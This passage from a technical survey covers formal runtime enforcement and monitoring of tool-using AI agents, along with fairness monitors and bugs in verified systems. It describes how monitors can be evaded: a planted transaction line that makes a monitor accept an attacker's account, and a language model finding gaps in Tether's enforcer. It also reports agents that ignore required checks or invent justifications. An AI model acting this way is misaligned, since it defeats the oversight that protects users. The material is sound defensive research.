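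Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per task with AGENT-C and 333 without it. For models like Claude, whose token probabilities are not available, AGENT-C must resend the whole prompt after each rejected call. When Kamath and colleagues imposed this restriction on the smaller Qwen3-8B, it generated about two thirds more text and completed 37% of the retail tasks instead of 42%.

The 100% in the table refers to tool calls. Kamath and colleagues translated the shop's and the airline's written policies into AGENT-C's language and judged each run by its final list of calls. They also proved that every run that ends without an error satisfies the translated rules. If they judged the runs by those same rules, the 100% confirms that the software works as proved, but it could not show that the translation had missed a requirement.

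Customer approval shows how much can depend on the translation. The agent sometimes needs the customer's explicit approval before it acts. Customers give this approval in conversation, which AGENT-C's rules don't cover, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records an approval in the run. The agent itself calls this tool, so a run can conform to the rules even if the customer never approved anything.

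### VIGIL: one query for each rule

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts its enforcer between the call and its execution. The paper addresses skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for agents. A skill's documentation often contains rules that no software enforces. For example, a skill from the data company Databricks requires the agent to stop if the Databricks command-line program is out of date. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, the version check failed and the agent carried on.

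VIGIL's policy language has six basic forms, and the hospital needs two of them. For a single patient, the rules are

$$\text{prec}(\textit{send}, \textit{give}), \qquad \text{until}(\textit{withdraw}, \textit{give}, \textit{send}).$$

The left-hand rule allows sending only if the patient has already consented. Like $\neg\textit{sending} \;\mathbf{W}\; \textit{given}$, it ignores withdrawals. The right-hand rule adds that after a withdrawal, the agent may not send until the patient consents again.

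In the hospital's faulty run, the withdrawal is event 3, and the agent now proposes event 4, sending the record. VIGIL lists the events and their order as facts, then turns each rule into a formula about the four events. The right-hand rule requires a new consent between events 3 and 4. The facts contain none, so Z3 reports that the facts and the formula contradict each other. Z3 also returns the condition that caused the contradiction, which lets VIGIL explain what went wrong.

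Each rule takes one such query. The queries are simple because VIGIL, unlike AGENT-C, doesn't check possible continuations of the run. It checks prohibitions and preconditions against the run so far, and checks rules about what must happen later when the run ends.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. VIGIL detected 69 of those and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 compliant runs. AgentSpec detected 34 and wrongly flagged 12. It evaluates a rule when the agent proposes the triggering action, but many of these violations depended on a file or a check from several steps earlier. AgentSpec detected 97% of the violations and VIGIL 99% on runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails and other text that the agent reads. A single call is usually enough to identify a violation in those runs. All the runs were recordings, so the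 results don't show whether an agent would still finish its task after VIGIL blocked a call.

VIGIL's errors came from the record of the agent's actions and from the language model's translation of the documentation, not from the solver. VIGIL treats any action missing from the record as if it didn't happen. In one run, a script made an unencrypted archive of a file and deleted the original without the integrity check that the policy requires in between. VIGIL missed this because both actions took place inside the script. In another run, the translation had left the word "bulk" out of a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged a harmless change to one appointment. Translation takes about 4 of the 4.4 seconds per run. A company could translate each skill once and reuse the result, which would leave about 0.3 seconds for the checks.

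### Tether: following data through the operating system

Suppose an agent uploads a harmless file, `report.txt`, to an outside website, then copies a patient's record into `report.txt` and runs the same upload command again. An enforcer has to allow the first upload and block the second. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving every file a label, from *Public* to *Secret*. When the agent copies a file, the label goes with it, through any number of intermediate files. After the copy, `report.txt` has the record's label, so the upload rule blocks the second upload.

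Tether runs each command in a temporary layer on top of the real file system and holds back the command's network requests. It translates the recorded system calls into a few kinds of action, such as *copy* and *upload*, and checks these against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests; otherwise it discards both.

System calls don't show exactly where data goes. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes the second now contains data from the first. This avoids missing a leak but causes false alarms. For instance, a search through all the files on a computer opens the secret ones too, so Tether assumes the agent has read them.

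Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, so their proofs apply to the same definitions that run. They proved, among other things, that no other rule can override a policy marked as required, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a refused action leaves all labels unchanged. For the 24-rule policy in their tests, they proved seven more statements about action sequences of any length, including that data labelled *Secret* never reaches an outside computer and that the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data.

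These proofs start from the translated actions, so they don't show that Tether translates system calls correctly. If it overlooked one way of copying a file, the copy would lack the label. Sistla and colleagues could only test the translation. They generated random chains of file operations with known results and had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get around the enforcer. At first 40% of its attacks succeeded, and one of the gaps involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. After repeated fixes, none succeeded.

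On recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding and system-administration agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). The 344 include only attacks in which Tether could trace every action, so none used databases or background processes. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks, so it would probably make more errors on new tasks. Tether can't detect an agent that inserts harmful code into a file it is allowed to edit, because no data goes anywhere it shouldn't. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that recording the system calls slowed their experiments, and they suggest faster tools.

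### Do the benchmarks record enough history?

AGENT-C, VIGIL and Tether all enforce rules about earlier events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual benchmarks can test such rules. They ran an existing monitor, MonPoly, on recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which individually harmless tool calls are harmful in combination.

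The initial rule set had five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or operating devices and changing settings. At least one rule fired in 71.8% of the STAC attacks and in 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. But a rule also fired in 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs, which is far too many for an enforcer that blocks actions.

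Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these figures. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user writes only one message, at the start. The rules therefore fired at every risky action, as a simple list of forbidden tools would have. In STAC, the user gives permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 attacks. In τ-bench, where customer and agent hold a conversation, the customer gives permission before a change in 52.5% of the runs. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a monitor would catch.

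AgentDojo and STAC also don't record when events happened, so they can't be used to test deadlines. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote their own logs to demonstrate a rule that consent to an export expires after 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and reported a violation when the same export was made after 48 hours. This test shows that the language can express the rule, but it doesn't measure how often agents break it.

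Where the runs contain useful history, using it improves the results. Kekatos and colleagues flagged only bank transfers to accounts that had not appeared in earlier transaction data, instead of flagging every transfer. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of the harmless banking runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%.

An attacker can exploit this rule by adding to the history. Kekatos and colleagues inserted one line into the text the agent reads, naming the attacker's account in the format of a real transaction. The monitor then accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. A similar rule about email recipients failed in 99% of cases.

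The repaired versions of both rules accept a payee or recipient only if the name came back in response to a lookup that the agent had made. The planted line wasn't a response to any lookup, and the attack never succeeded again. Detection and false alarms didn't change. Without an attacker, the weak and repaired rules give identical results, so the difference shows only in tests that include such an attack. The repair doesn't help if the attacker controls the database used for the lookup.

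The hospital would face the same problem if its enforcer took consent status from the agent's history. The enforcer must not treat an email containing the line "Patient 17: consent given" as output from the register. AGENT-C's direct lookups avoid this particular attack because planted text doesn't change the database.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve details of every event, including its time, its source, any approval it relies on, and the state before and after. They add that a field for approvals is useless if the user never gets the chance to approve anything.

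### AWS Greenlight

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a preview of Greenlight, a system that enforces companies' rules on their own agents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight denies an agent access to all tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts policies from documents that the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Before people approve a change, they can check which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight then installs the policies in a gateway or sandbox that sits outside the agent's own software and checks every tool call.

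As described, Greenlight applies automated reasoning to the policies, to find rules that contradict each other and routes to resources that the agent shouldn't reach. These problems are well suited to proof, like the questions that policy provers answer. Stopping agents from breaking company rules, as the article's title promises, also requires that the drafted policies match what the company means and that every relevant action pass through the gateway. Analysing the policies doesn't establish either of these conditions.

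AWS predicts that Greenlight will help companies delegate more complex work, but Pogorelec reports no test results to support this. The early users mostly describe planned uses. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage auditing software, wants to check its agents against thousands of lenders' policies, and Delta Air Lines plans to check its agents against its own policies.

Strands Box, the sandbox that Greenlight can use, also suits only some agents. Sistla and colleagues, several of whom work for Amazon's competitor Google, could not run their benchmarks in it because it supports only a restricted set of commands, not arbitrary programs.

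### Formal enforcers and language-model judges

Instead of a formal enforcer, a company can have a second language model judge each call. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode that works this way. Li and colleagues and Sistla and colleagues compared their enforcers with such judges on the same recorded runs:

| Runs | Enforcer: violations caught | Enforcer: harmless runs flagged | Judge: violations caught | Judge: harmless runs flagged |
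|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents using skills (VIGIL) | 69 of 72 | 8 of 80 | 48 of 72 | 5 of 80 |
| AgentDojo (VIGIL) | 298 of 300 | 35 of 329 | 297 of 300 | 34 of 329 |
| System administration (Tether) | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 |
| Software engineering (Tether) | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 |

The judge in the lower two rows, based on Claude Sonnet 5, had Tether's complete policy. It sometimes allowed connections that the policy forbids, and it could give different verdicts on the same run. On AgentDojo, though, the judge and the enforcer performed practically the same, and on the software tasks the judge missed two attacks but raised a third as many false alarms as the enforcer. The comparison with Tether also leaves out every attack that Tether can't trace, some of which a judge might catch.

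Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, tested live agents, which could try something else after a block. Their enforcer, ContrAgent, checks rules in temporal logic before each call by formula progression. On 280 customer-service tasks, some of which the rules forbid, they obtained these results:

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
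|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Language-model judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The judge prevented nearly all violations but also blocked most of the legitimate work. The test favoured ContrAgent, because the benchmark states its rules as explicit conditions that are easy to turn into formulas. Two of the three authors also work for the company whose software ContrAgent grew out of. Still, agents completed far more tasks under ContrAgent than under the judge. A formal enforcer is the better choice for a company with precise rules and thousands of calls a day, provided the company can afford to have the rules translated and checked.

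Judges are more useful when a violation depends on what a text means. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, five general rules from Kekatos and colleagues flagged only 24% of the unsafe cases. Most of the others involved harms such as misinformation or dangerous advice, which can't be detected from the order of the calls. Xiao and colleagues caught 87% of the same unsafe cases with more specific rules, based on the benchmark's own list of risks and written in a language that can also search text for patterns. But when they replayed AgentDojo attacks, 82% of those that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call, and some of these only changed what the agent wrote in its reply.

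Some rules need both methods. One of the manuals that Anand and colleagues formalised allows business-class flights only for an urgent reason, and their unguarded agents often invented one. A formula can require an urgent reason, but something has to decide whether the traveller gave one. MENTOR uses a language model to label the task and some tool results, then checks the labelled events with ordinary software. The hospital could handle emailed consent the same way. If a patient writes "I suppose that's fine, but ask my daughter first", a language model would have to decide whether this counts as consent, and a wrong label would let the record through even though the check worked correctly.

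## Constraints on rates and on equal treatment

A language model that decides whether an email counts as consent will sometimes be wrong. A hospital that accepts this may still require, for example, that the agent send at most one record in 10,000 without consent. One wrong transfer doesn't break this limit, since it may be the one allowed. A single trajectory also can't show whether the agent follows the hospital's rule that patients who differ only in ethnicity get the same priority.

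### Hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general definition of such constraints. An ordinary property $P$ is a set of trajectories. If $T$ is the set of all trajectories a system can produce, the system has the property when $T \subseteq P$, so we can judge each trajectory on its own. A hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ is a set of sets of trajectories, and the system has it when $T \in \mathbf{H}$, so we judge the whole set at once. For the priority rule, $\mathbf{H}$ contains every set in which any two trajectories that differ only in the patient's ethnicity show the same priority.

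Clarkson and Schneider's examples come from security. One is a service level agreement, such as a limit on the average response time. Another is secure information flow, which requires that secret data not influence what outsiders can observe. The priority rule has the same form as secure information flow, with ethnicity in place of the secret data.

If a system satisfies an ordinary property $P$, it still does after engineers remove some of its trajectories, because the remaining ones are all in $P$. But removing the fastest responses raises the average response time. A limit on an average may therefore hold for a design and fail for a program that does only part of what the design allows.

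### Computing the probability of a violation

To check a limit on a rate, we also need to know how probable each trajectory is. The simplest formal model with this information is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. For example, suppose the hospital measures what happens to records queued by its original agent, which doesn't check the register again before sending:

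| Current state | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Queued, consent given | Sent with consent | 0.99 |
| Queued, consent given | Queued, consent withdrawn | 0.01 |
| Queued, consent withdrawn | Sent without consent | 0.8 |
| Queued, consent withdrawn | Queued, consent given | 0.2 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent eventually sends a record without consent if consent is in force now, and $q$ the same probability if the patient has withdrawn it. Then

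$$p = 0.01\,q, \qquad q = 0.8 + 0.2\,p.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $p = 0.008 + 0.002\,p$, so $p = 0.008/0.998 \approx 0.00802$. The agent sends about 8 in every 1,000 queued records without consent.

A probabilistic model checker sets up one such equation for each state and solves them all together. An ordinary search would report only that the forbidden state is reachable. Here the hospital can check a formula such as

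$$\mathbf{P}_{\leq 0.01}(\mathbf{F}\,\textit{bad}),$$

which means that the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is at most 1%. The agent satisfies this limit but would fail a limit of 1 in 1,000.

The calculation is exact, but it depends on measured inputs. If patients withdraw consent in 2% of cases instead of 1%, $p$ rises to 1.6% and the agent also breaks the 1% limit. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) therefore list calibration against measured behaviour as a condition for any guarantee of this kind. They also warn that when a model is too large to solve, people may replace the calculation with simulation without saying so.

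Statistical model checking simulates runs of the model, counts how many break the constraint, and estimates how often this happens, with a confidence interval. The result is weaker than a solver's, but the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of states, so the method works for models too large for a solver.

### Small failure rates and clean tests

A failure rate that looks negligible for one action may be serious for an agent that acts thousands of times. If each action has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation in 10,000 actions is

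$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

To bring this 63% down to 1%, the hospital would need a failure rate of about one in a million per action.

The result depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose the only cause of failure is a faulty register that spoils either all 10,000 actions or none. The chance of any violation is then 1 in 10,000, but if one occurs, all 10,000 actions fail. At the other extreme, if exactly one action in every 10,000 fails, a violation is certain. The expected number of violations is one in both of these cases, as it is when failures are independent.

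Testing can put an upper bound on the violation rate. Suppose the hospital tests its agent in 3,000 independent runs and finds no violation. If the true rate per run is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.001, so the hospital can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. With one violation, the bound would be about 1 in 630.

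The 3,000 clean runs give only limited reassurance. If each run contains one action and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, at least one violation in 10,000 actions is practically certain. To support a rate of at most one in a million, the hospital would need about three million clean runs. The runs also have to resemble the agent's real work. The bound doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker who tries emails until one deceives the agent isn't drawing them at random.

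### ProbGuard: predicting violations from past runs

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use a Markov chain to intervene before a violation happens. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works as follows:

1. Experts choose predicates that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is one state of the chain.
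2. Software records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows each other state. In the stove example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 16.85%.
3. The probabilistic model checker PRISM calculates, for every state, the probability that the agent stays safe from then on.
4. During a run, ProbGuard looks up this probability for the current state. If it is below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

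Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
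| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent resulted in about half as many unsafe runs as stopping it below the low threshold of 0.3, with almost no further loss of completed tasks. Stopping it below 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but the robot then finished only about one task in ten.

ProbGuard can be used without knowing how an agent makes decisions, so Wang and colleagues also tested it on Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios, it gave a warning before every collision or traffic violation. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead. In three scenarios, though, the warning came less than a second ahead, and one came only 0.01 seconds ahead, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the check takes. Warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead required a threshold of 0.7,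 at which ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive.

The learned probabilities are rough because Wang and colleagues recorded only 30 runs per task or scenario. They calculate that the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the computed probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one. For driving, a weaker guarantee would take 185 to 1,016 runs. Even an error of 10 percentage points is far too large for checking a limit such as 1 in 10,000.

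The probabilities of rare steps are particularly hard to estimate, because a step that never occurred in the recordings could have a true probability of one in a million or one in a hundred. In the household chains, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible step so that unrecorded steps aren't treated as impossible. If the agent has visited a state 30 times and four next states are possible, a step that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. The driving chains don't use this correction, so such a step gets a probability of zero.

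The chain also assumes that the future depends only on the current combination of predicates. If a robot behaves differently after an earlier mistake and no predicate records that mistake, the predictions can be wrong no matter how many runs were used to build the chain.

### When a predicate is itself uncertain

An enforcer may also have to work with uncertain facts. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* gives an example in which an agent uses a tool to redact sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B, and sends it to an outside company. A classifier estimates a 90% chance that file A contains sensitive data and a 20% chance that file B does. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. Sensitive data leaks if file B contains any, or if file A does and the redaction fails.

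If the three facts are independent, the chance that the data from A leaks is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is

$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272.$$

But the tool may fail on the kind of data that file A contains. The probability of a leak from A can then be as high as 0.1, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1. If this leak never coincides with sensitive data in file B, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. An enforcer that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would allow the upload if it assumed independence and block it if it assumed the worst case.

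The difference can be much larger. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, assuming the runs fail independently cuts the calculated failure rate from 10% to 1%. But the tool will probably miss the same name both times, so the actual rate stays at 10%.

The method therefore searches for the highest risk that any pattern of dependence could produce. An exact search must consider every combination of true and false facts, and each added fact doubles the number of combinations. A faster version tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. It may overestimate the worst-case risk but never underestimates it, so an enforcer that uses it never allows an action whose worst-case risk is above the threshold.

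This guarantee assumes that the enforcer starts with correct limits on each probability. Engineers can get these limits from tests, using the same kind of calculation that turned 3,000 clean runs into a bound of 1 in 1,000, so the limits hold only with a stated confidence. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make the classifier or the redaction tool fail more often, and that someone has correctly described how each tool passes data on. This is very hard to describe for an agent that writes its own scripts.

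The researchers tried the fast version on 574 recorded runs from two benchmarks, with risk thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%. It blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was above the threshold, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. A simulation that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the risky actions on one benchmark and 8% to 21% on the other. The average delay was 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. The researchers generated the classifier's probabilities and the tool's failure rates at random, and left out the more complicated runs because they couldn't calculate the exact answer for them. The test therefore shows that the method calculates worst-case risks well, but it doesn't measure how many real leaks the method would prevent.

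The worst-case bound becomes too pessimistic to be useful on long runs. If 100 files each have a 1% chance of containing sensitive data and the agent combines them all, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 63% if the risks are independent. According to the paper, its bound can approach 100% even when every individual risk is tiny. Engineers can prevent this only by finding out how the risks are related.

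### Checking two copies side by side

For equal treatment, we can often avoid probabilities altogether. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, a temporal logic that can refer to several trajectories at once. The priority rule becomes

$$\forall \pi\; \forall \pi': \;\; \mathbf{G}\,\textit{alike}(\pi, \pi') \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\big(\textit{priority}(\pi) = \textit{priority}(\pi')\big).$$

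For any two trajectories $\pi$ and $\pi'$, if their inputs always agree in everything except ethnicity, their priorities always agree too.

A model checker that handles only ordinary constraints can check this rule with a technique called self-composition:

1. Make two copies of the triage program, the software that assigns priorities, and treat them as one system. A state of the new system is a pair of states, one from each copy.
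2. Start the copies with every possible pair of patients who differ only in ethnicity, and give both copies the same information about everything else, such as free beds.
3. Forbid every pair in which both copies have finished and their priorities differ.
4. Search for a forbidden pair in the usual way.

The comparison between two trajectories is now a state constraint on one larger system. If the program treats two patients differently, the counterexample consists of both runs, so engineers can see where the runs diverge. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes how engineers can check such constraints with the tools they already use for industrial designs.

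Combining two copies of a model squares the number of states. Two copies of the nine-state consent model have 81 combined states, and two copies of a model with a million states have a trillion. Network verifiers can use the same construction by treating two copies of a network as one. This doubles the number of neurons, so the maximum number of cases for a network with $n$ ReLU neurons rises from $2^n$ to $2^{2n}$.

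Such a proof covers every pair of patients in the formal model, but the rule is narrow. Suppose the triage program ignores ethnicity and gives lower priority to patients from certain postcodes. Two patients who differ only in ethnicity have the same postcode, so the program passes. If one ethnic group mostly lives in those postcodes, its members still wait longer. To rule this out, the hospital would have to let the postcode differ between the copies as well, or compare whole groups, which takes more than two copies because a group's average depends on all its members.

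### COMPAS and loan decisions

Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, checked two sets of recorded decisions against fairness rules, one from COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and one from a loan approval system. They used deontic operators to write five rules for each system, linked each predicate to a column of the data, and used the solver Z3 to check whether the data satisfied the rules. They report that COMPAS fails three rules and the loan system fails two, and conclude that neither system is ethical.

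The formulas don't support this conclusion. In deontic logic, forbidding a statement means requiring its negation, and the negation of "if $a$ then $b$" is "$a$ and not $b$". Priya T.V. and Rao express "labelling people as likely reoffenders because of their race is forbidden" by forbidding the statement "if the person is African-American, the system labels them a likely reoffender". The result requires every person in the data to be African-American and not to have the label. The three rules that COMPAS failed come out as follows:

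| Intended rule | What the formula requires of each person in the data |
|---|---|
| The system assesses people without using race | If the person isn't African-American, they reoffended |
| The system doesn't label people because of race | The person is African-American and has a risk score below 5 |
| The system doesn't label people without prior offences | The person has no prior offences and has a risk score below 5 |

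Any data set that includes a white defendant violates the middle rule, however fair the software is. The top rule is flawed because Priya T.V. and Rao linked the predicate "the system assesses this person" to a column that records whether the person reoffended. Their counterexample to this rule is someone with a risk score of 1 and a recorded outcome of 1, which looks like a wrong forecast about one person and has no clear connection to race. COMPAS may well be biased, but these checks don't show that it is.

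One of the passes is equally uninformative, because the code defines "may appeal" as "was rejected", which automatically satisfies the rule that rejected loan applicants may appeal.

The most useful check is a loan rule that compares pairs of applicants, as self-composition does. It requires that any two applicants with similar credit scores and incomes get the same decision, and the data violate it. Priya T.V. and Rao interpret this as a gender disparity, but gender isn't in the formula, and two applicants who got different decisions may also differ in something else that matters, such as their debts.

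Priya T.V. and Rao state that they checked only recorded decisions, not the software's internal workings or training. Even if the data had satisfied every rule, the result would have covered only the people in the data, and the system could still treat the next applicant unfairly. But two similar applicants with different decisions are enough to refute the claim that the system always treats similar applicants alike, provided the records are accurate and the formula expresses the rule correctly.

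### Monitoring group fairness during operation

A monitor can keep collecting decisions after the system goes into use. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that estimate how differently a system treats two groups. In their main example, a bank decides on one loan application after another. One measure of fairness, called demographic parity, is the difference between the two groups' chances of getting a loan:

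$$\rho(\textit{yes} \mid A) - \rho(\textit{yes} \mid B).$$

After each decision, the monitor updates an interval that contains the true difference with a stated confidence. An update takes less than a millisecond.

Suppose the hospital uses such a monitor on its triage program and wants 95% confidence. After $t$ patients from each group, the formula of Henzinger and colleagues gives a margin of error of

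$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{t}\,\ln 40}.$$

With 1,000 patients from each group, the margin is 8.6 percentage points. If the program has given urgent priority to 32% of group A and 27% of group B, the true difference could be anywhere from −3.6 to 13.6 points, so the monitor can't yet determine which group has the advantage. If the rates are still 32% and 27% after 10,000 patients from each group, the interval is 2.3 to 7.7 points, which is evidence of a real difference. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 74,000 patients from each group.

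This margin is valid only if the hospital checks once, at a time chosen in advance. If it checks every day and raises the alarm the first time the interval excludes zero, it has many chances to raise a false alarm. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also give wider intervals, for which the stated confidence applies to all the checks together. For 10,000 patients from each group, their formula gives a margin of 6.2 points instead of 2.7, so the same data would no longer justify an alarm.

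The monitors can be used without knowing how the system makes its decisions, but their estimates rely on it behaving like a Markov chain with fixed probabilities. If the hospital retrains its triage program halfway through, the estimate mixes data from the old program and the new one. When part of the state is hidden, for example because the bank doesn't disclose credit scores, the system must also have already settled into its long-run behaviour, and there must be a known bound on how quickly the influence of its past states fades.

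Henzinger and colleagues also explain why they judge the current run rather than the average over all possible runs. If someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, then tosses only the chosen coin forever, the process is fair on average because heads and tails are equally likely before the pick. Yet every actual run is heavily biased one way or the other. Similarly, a hospital that chose at random between two triage programs with opposite biases would be fair on average, but its patients would be subject to the bias of whichever program it chose.

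### What would have happened to a different patient

Group fairness doesn't guarantee that the program treats any individual fairly. It could give urgent priority to the same share of both groups while choosing the wrong people in one of them. Conversely, if one group is sicker on average, its members should get urgent priority more often, so a difference in their rates is not a sign of bias.

The rule about patients who differ only in ethnicity avoids both problems, but a monitor that only watches decisions can't check it. Suppose patient 17 gets low priority. To find out whether the program broke the rule, we need to know what priority it would have given a patient with the same symptoms, age and history but a different ethnicity, arriving at the same moment. No such patient arrived, and although the monitor can look for a similar one in the same run, real patients differ in many ways and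 the number of free beds may have changed between the two arrivals.

The same difficulty affects some group measures. Equal opportunity compares across groups how often people who would repay a loan get one. The bank can see whether the applicants it accepted repay, but it never finds out whether those it rejected would have.

If software makes the decision, the hospital can run a second copy with only the patient's ethnicity changed and compare the two priorities. This is self-composition applied to one real patient at a time, and it can catch a violation before anyone acts on the priority. If the program's output is partly random, as a language model's usually is, the comparison has to be repeated many times, because two answers can differ by chance.

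Even then, the second copy shows only how the program responds to a changed entry in its input. If the patient's notes mention a language or a place of birth, someone has to decide whether to change those too. If doctors have taken one group's pain less seriously for years, the notes may record milder symptoms than the patient had. Both copies use the same notes, so they can give the same priority even when it is too low.

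## The assumptions behind every guarantee

A fairness check can work as designed and still miss a bias in the notes it compares. The consent rule has a similar weakness. Suppose a patient's letter withdrawing consent reaches the hospital on Monday morning, but a clerk doesn't enter it in the register until Tuesday morning. On Monday afternoon, the agent sends the patient's record to a clinic while the register still shows consent.

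None of the three procedures prevents this. The model checker searched every state of the corrected agent and found no forbidden one. The inductive invariant holds at every step. The enforcer looked up the patient on Monday afternoon, found *given*, and let the record through. All three rely on the predicate *given*, which describes the register, but the hospital's duty is to respect what the patient decided.

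The engineers can add the letter to the formal model, as a variable for what the patient has told the hospital. The model checker then finds a violation in which the patient consents, the agent queues the record, the letter arrives, and the agent sends the record. No change to the agent can prevent this, short of never sending anything, because the agent can't read unopened post. Holding every record for a day doesn't help either, since another letter may arrive during that day. As long as clerks enter every letter within a day, the hospital can guarantee at most that the agent never starts sending a record more than a day after a withdrawal arrives, unless the patient has consented again.

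### Six assumptions

The late letter breaks one of six assumptions that connect a formal guarantee to a system in use. Each of them could fail at the hospital:

| Assumption | A possible failure |
|---|---|
| The predicates match the world | The register shows *given* after the patient has withdrawn consent by letter |
| The formal model includes every relevant behaviour | A network program resends a failed transfer an hour later, after the patient has withdrawn consent |
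| The specification says what people meant | The patient agreed to share the record with one clinic, but the formula doesn't mention clinics |
| Every relevant action passes through the enforcer | An old maintenance account lets the agent send files directly |
| The trusted base is correct | A database bug returns a different patient's consent status |
| The system has not changed since the check | An update adds the status *partial*, which the register reports to older software as *given* |

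A monitor needs no formal model of the system, but the other five assumptions still apply. For example, it can't check an action it doesn't observe.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for failures of this kind in real software. A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to keep their data consistent even when messages get lost or a computer crashes. The study covered three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. By reviewing and testing the code, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

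| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the clients | 11 | The server deletes its old backup before it has safely written the new one, so a crash in between destroys data |
| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal at the wrong moment can make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A test contains a check that can never fail |
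| Communication protocols, the verified core | 0 | |

Many of the 11 bugs in the connecting code arose because the network or the disk behaved in ways that the proof didn't allow for. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. When a message arrived twice, the receiving server applied the old update again and could overwrite newer data. If the hospital kept copies of its consent register on such servers, a repeated message could change an entry from *withdrawn* back to *given*.

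In Verdi, even code generated from the verified part could crash, because the proof didn't cover memory use. When a server had been offline, a function listed the entries the server had missed, calling itself once for each entry. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory for these calls.

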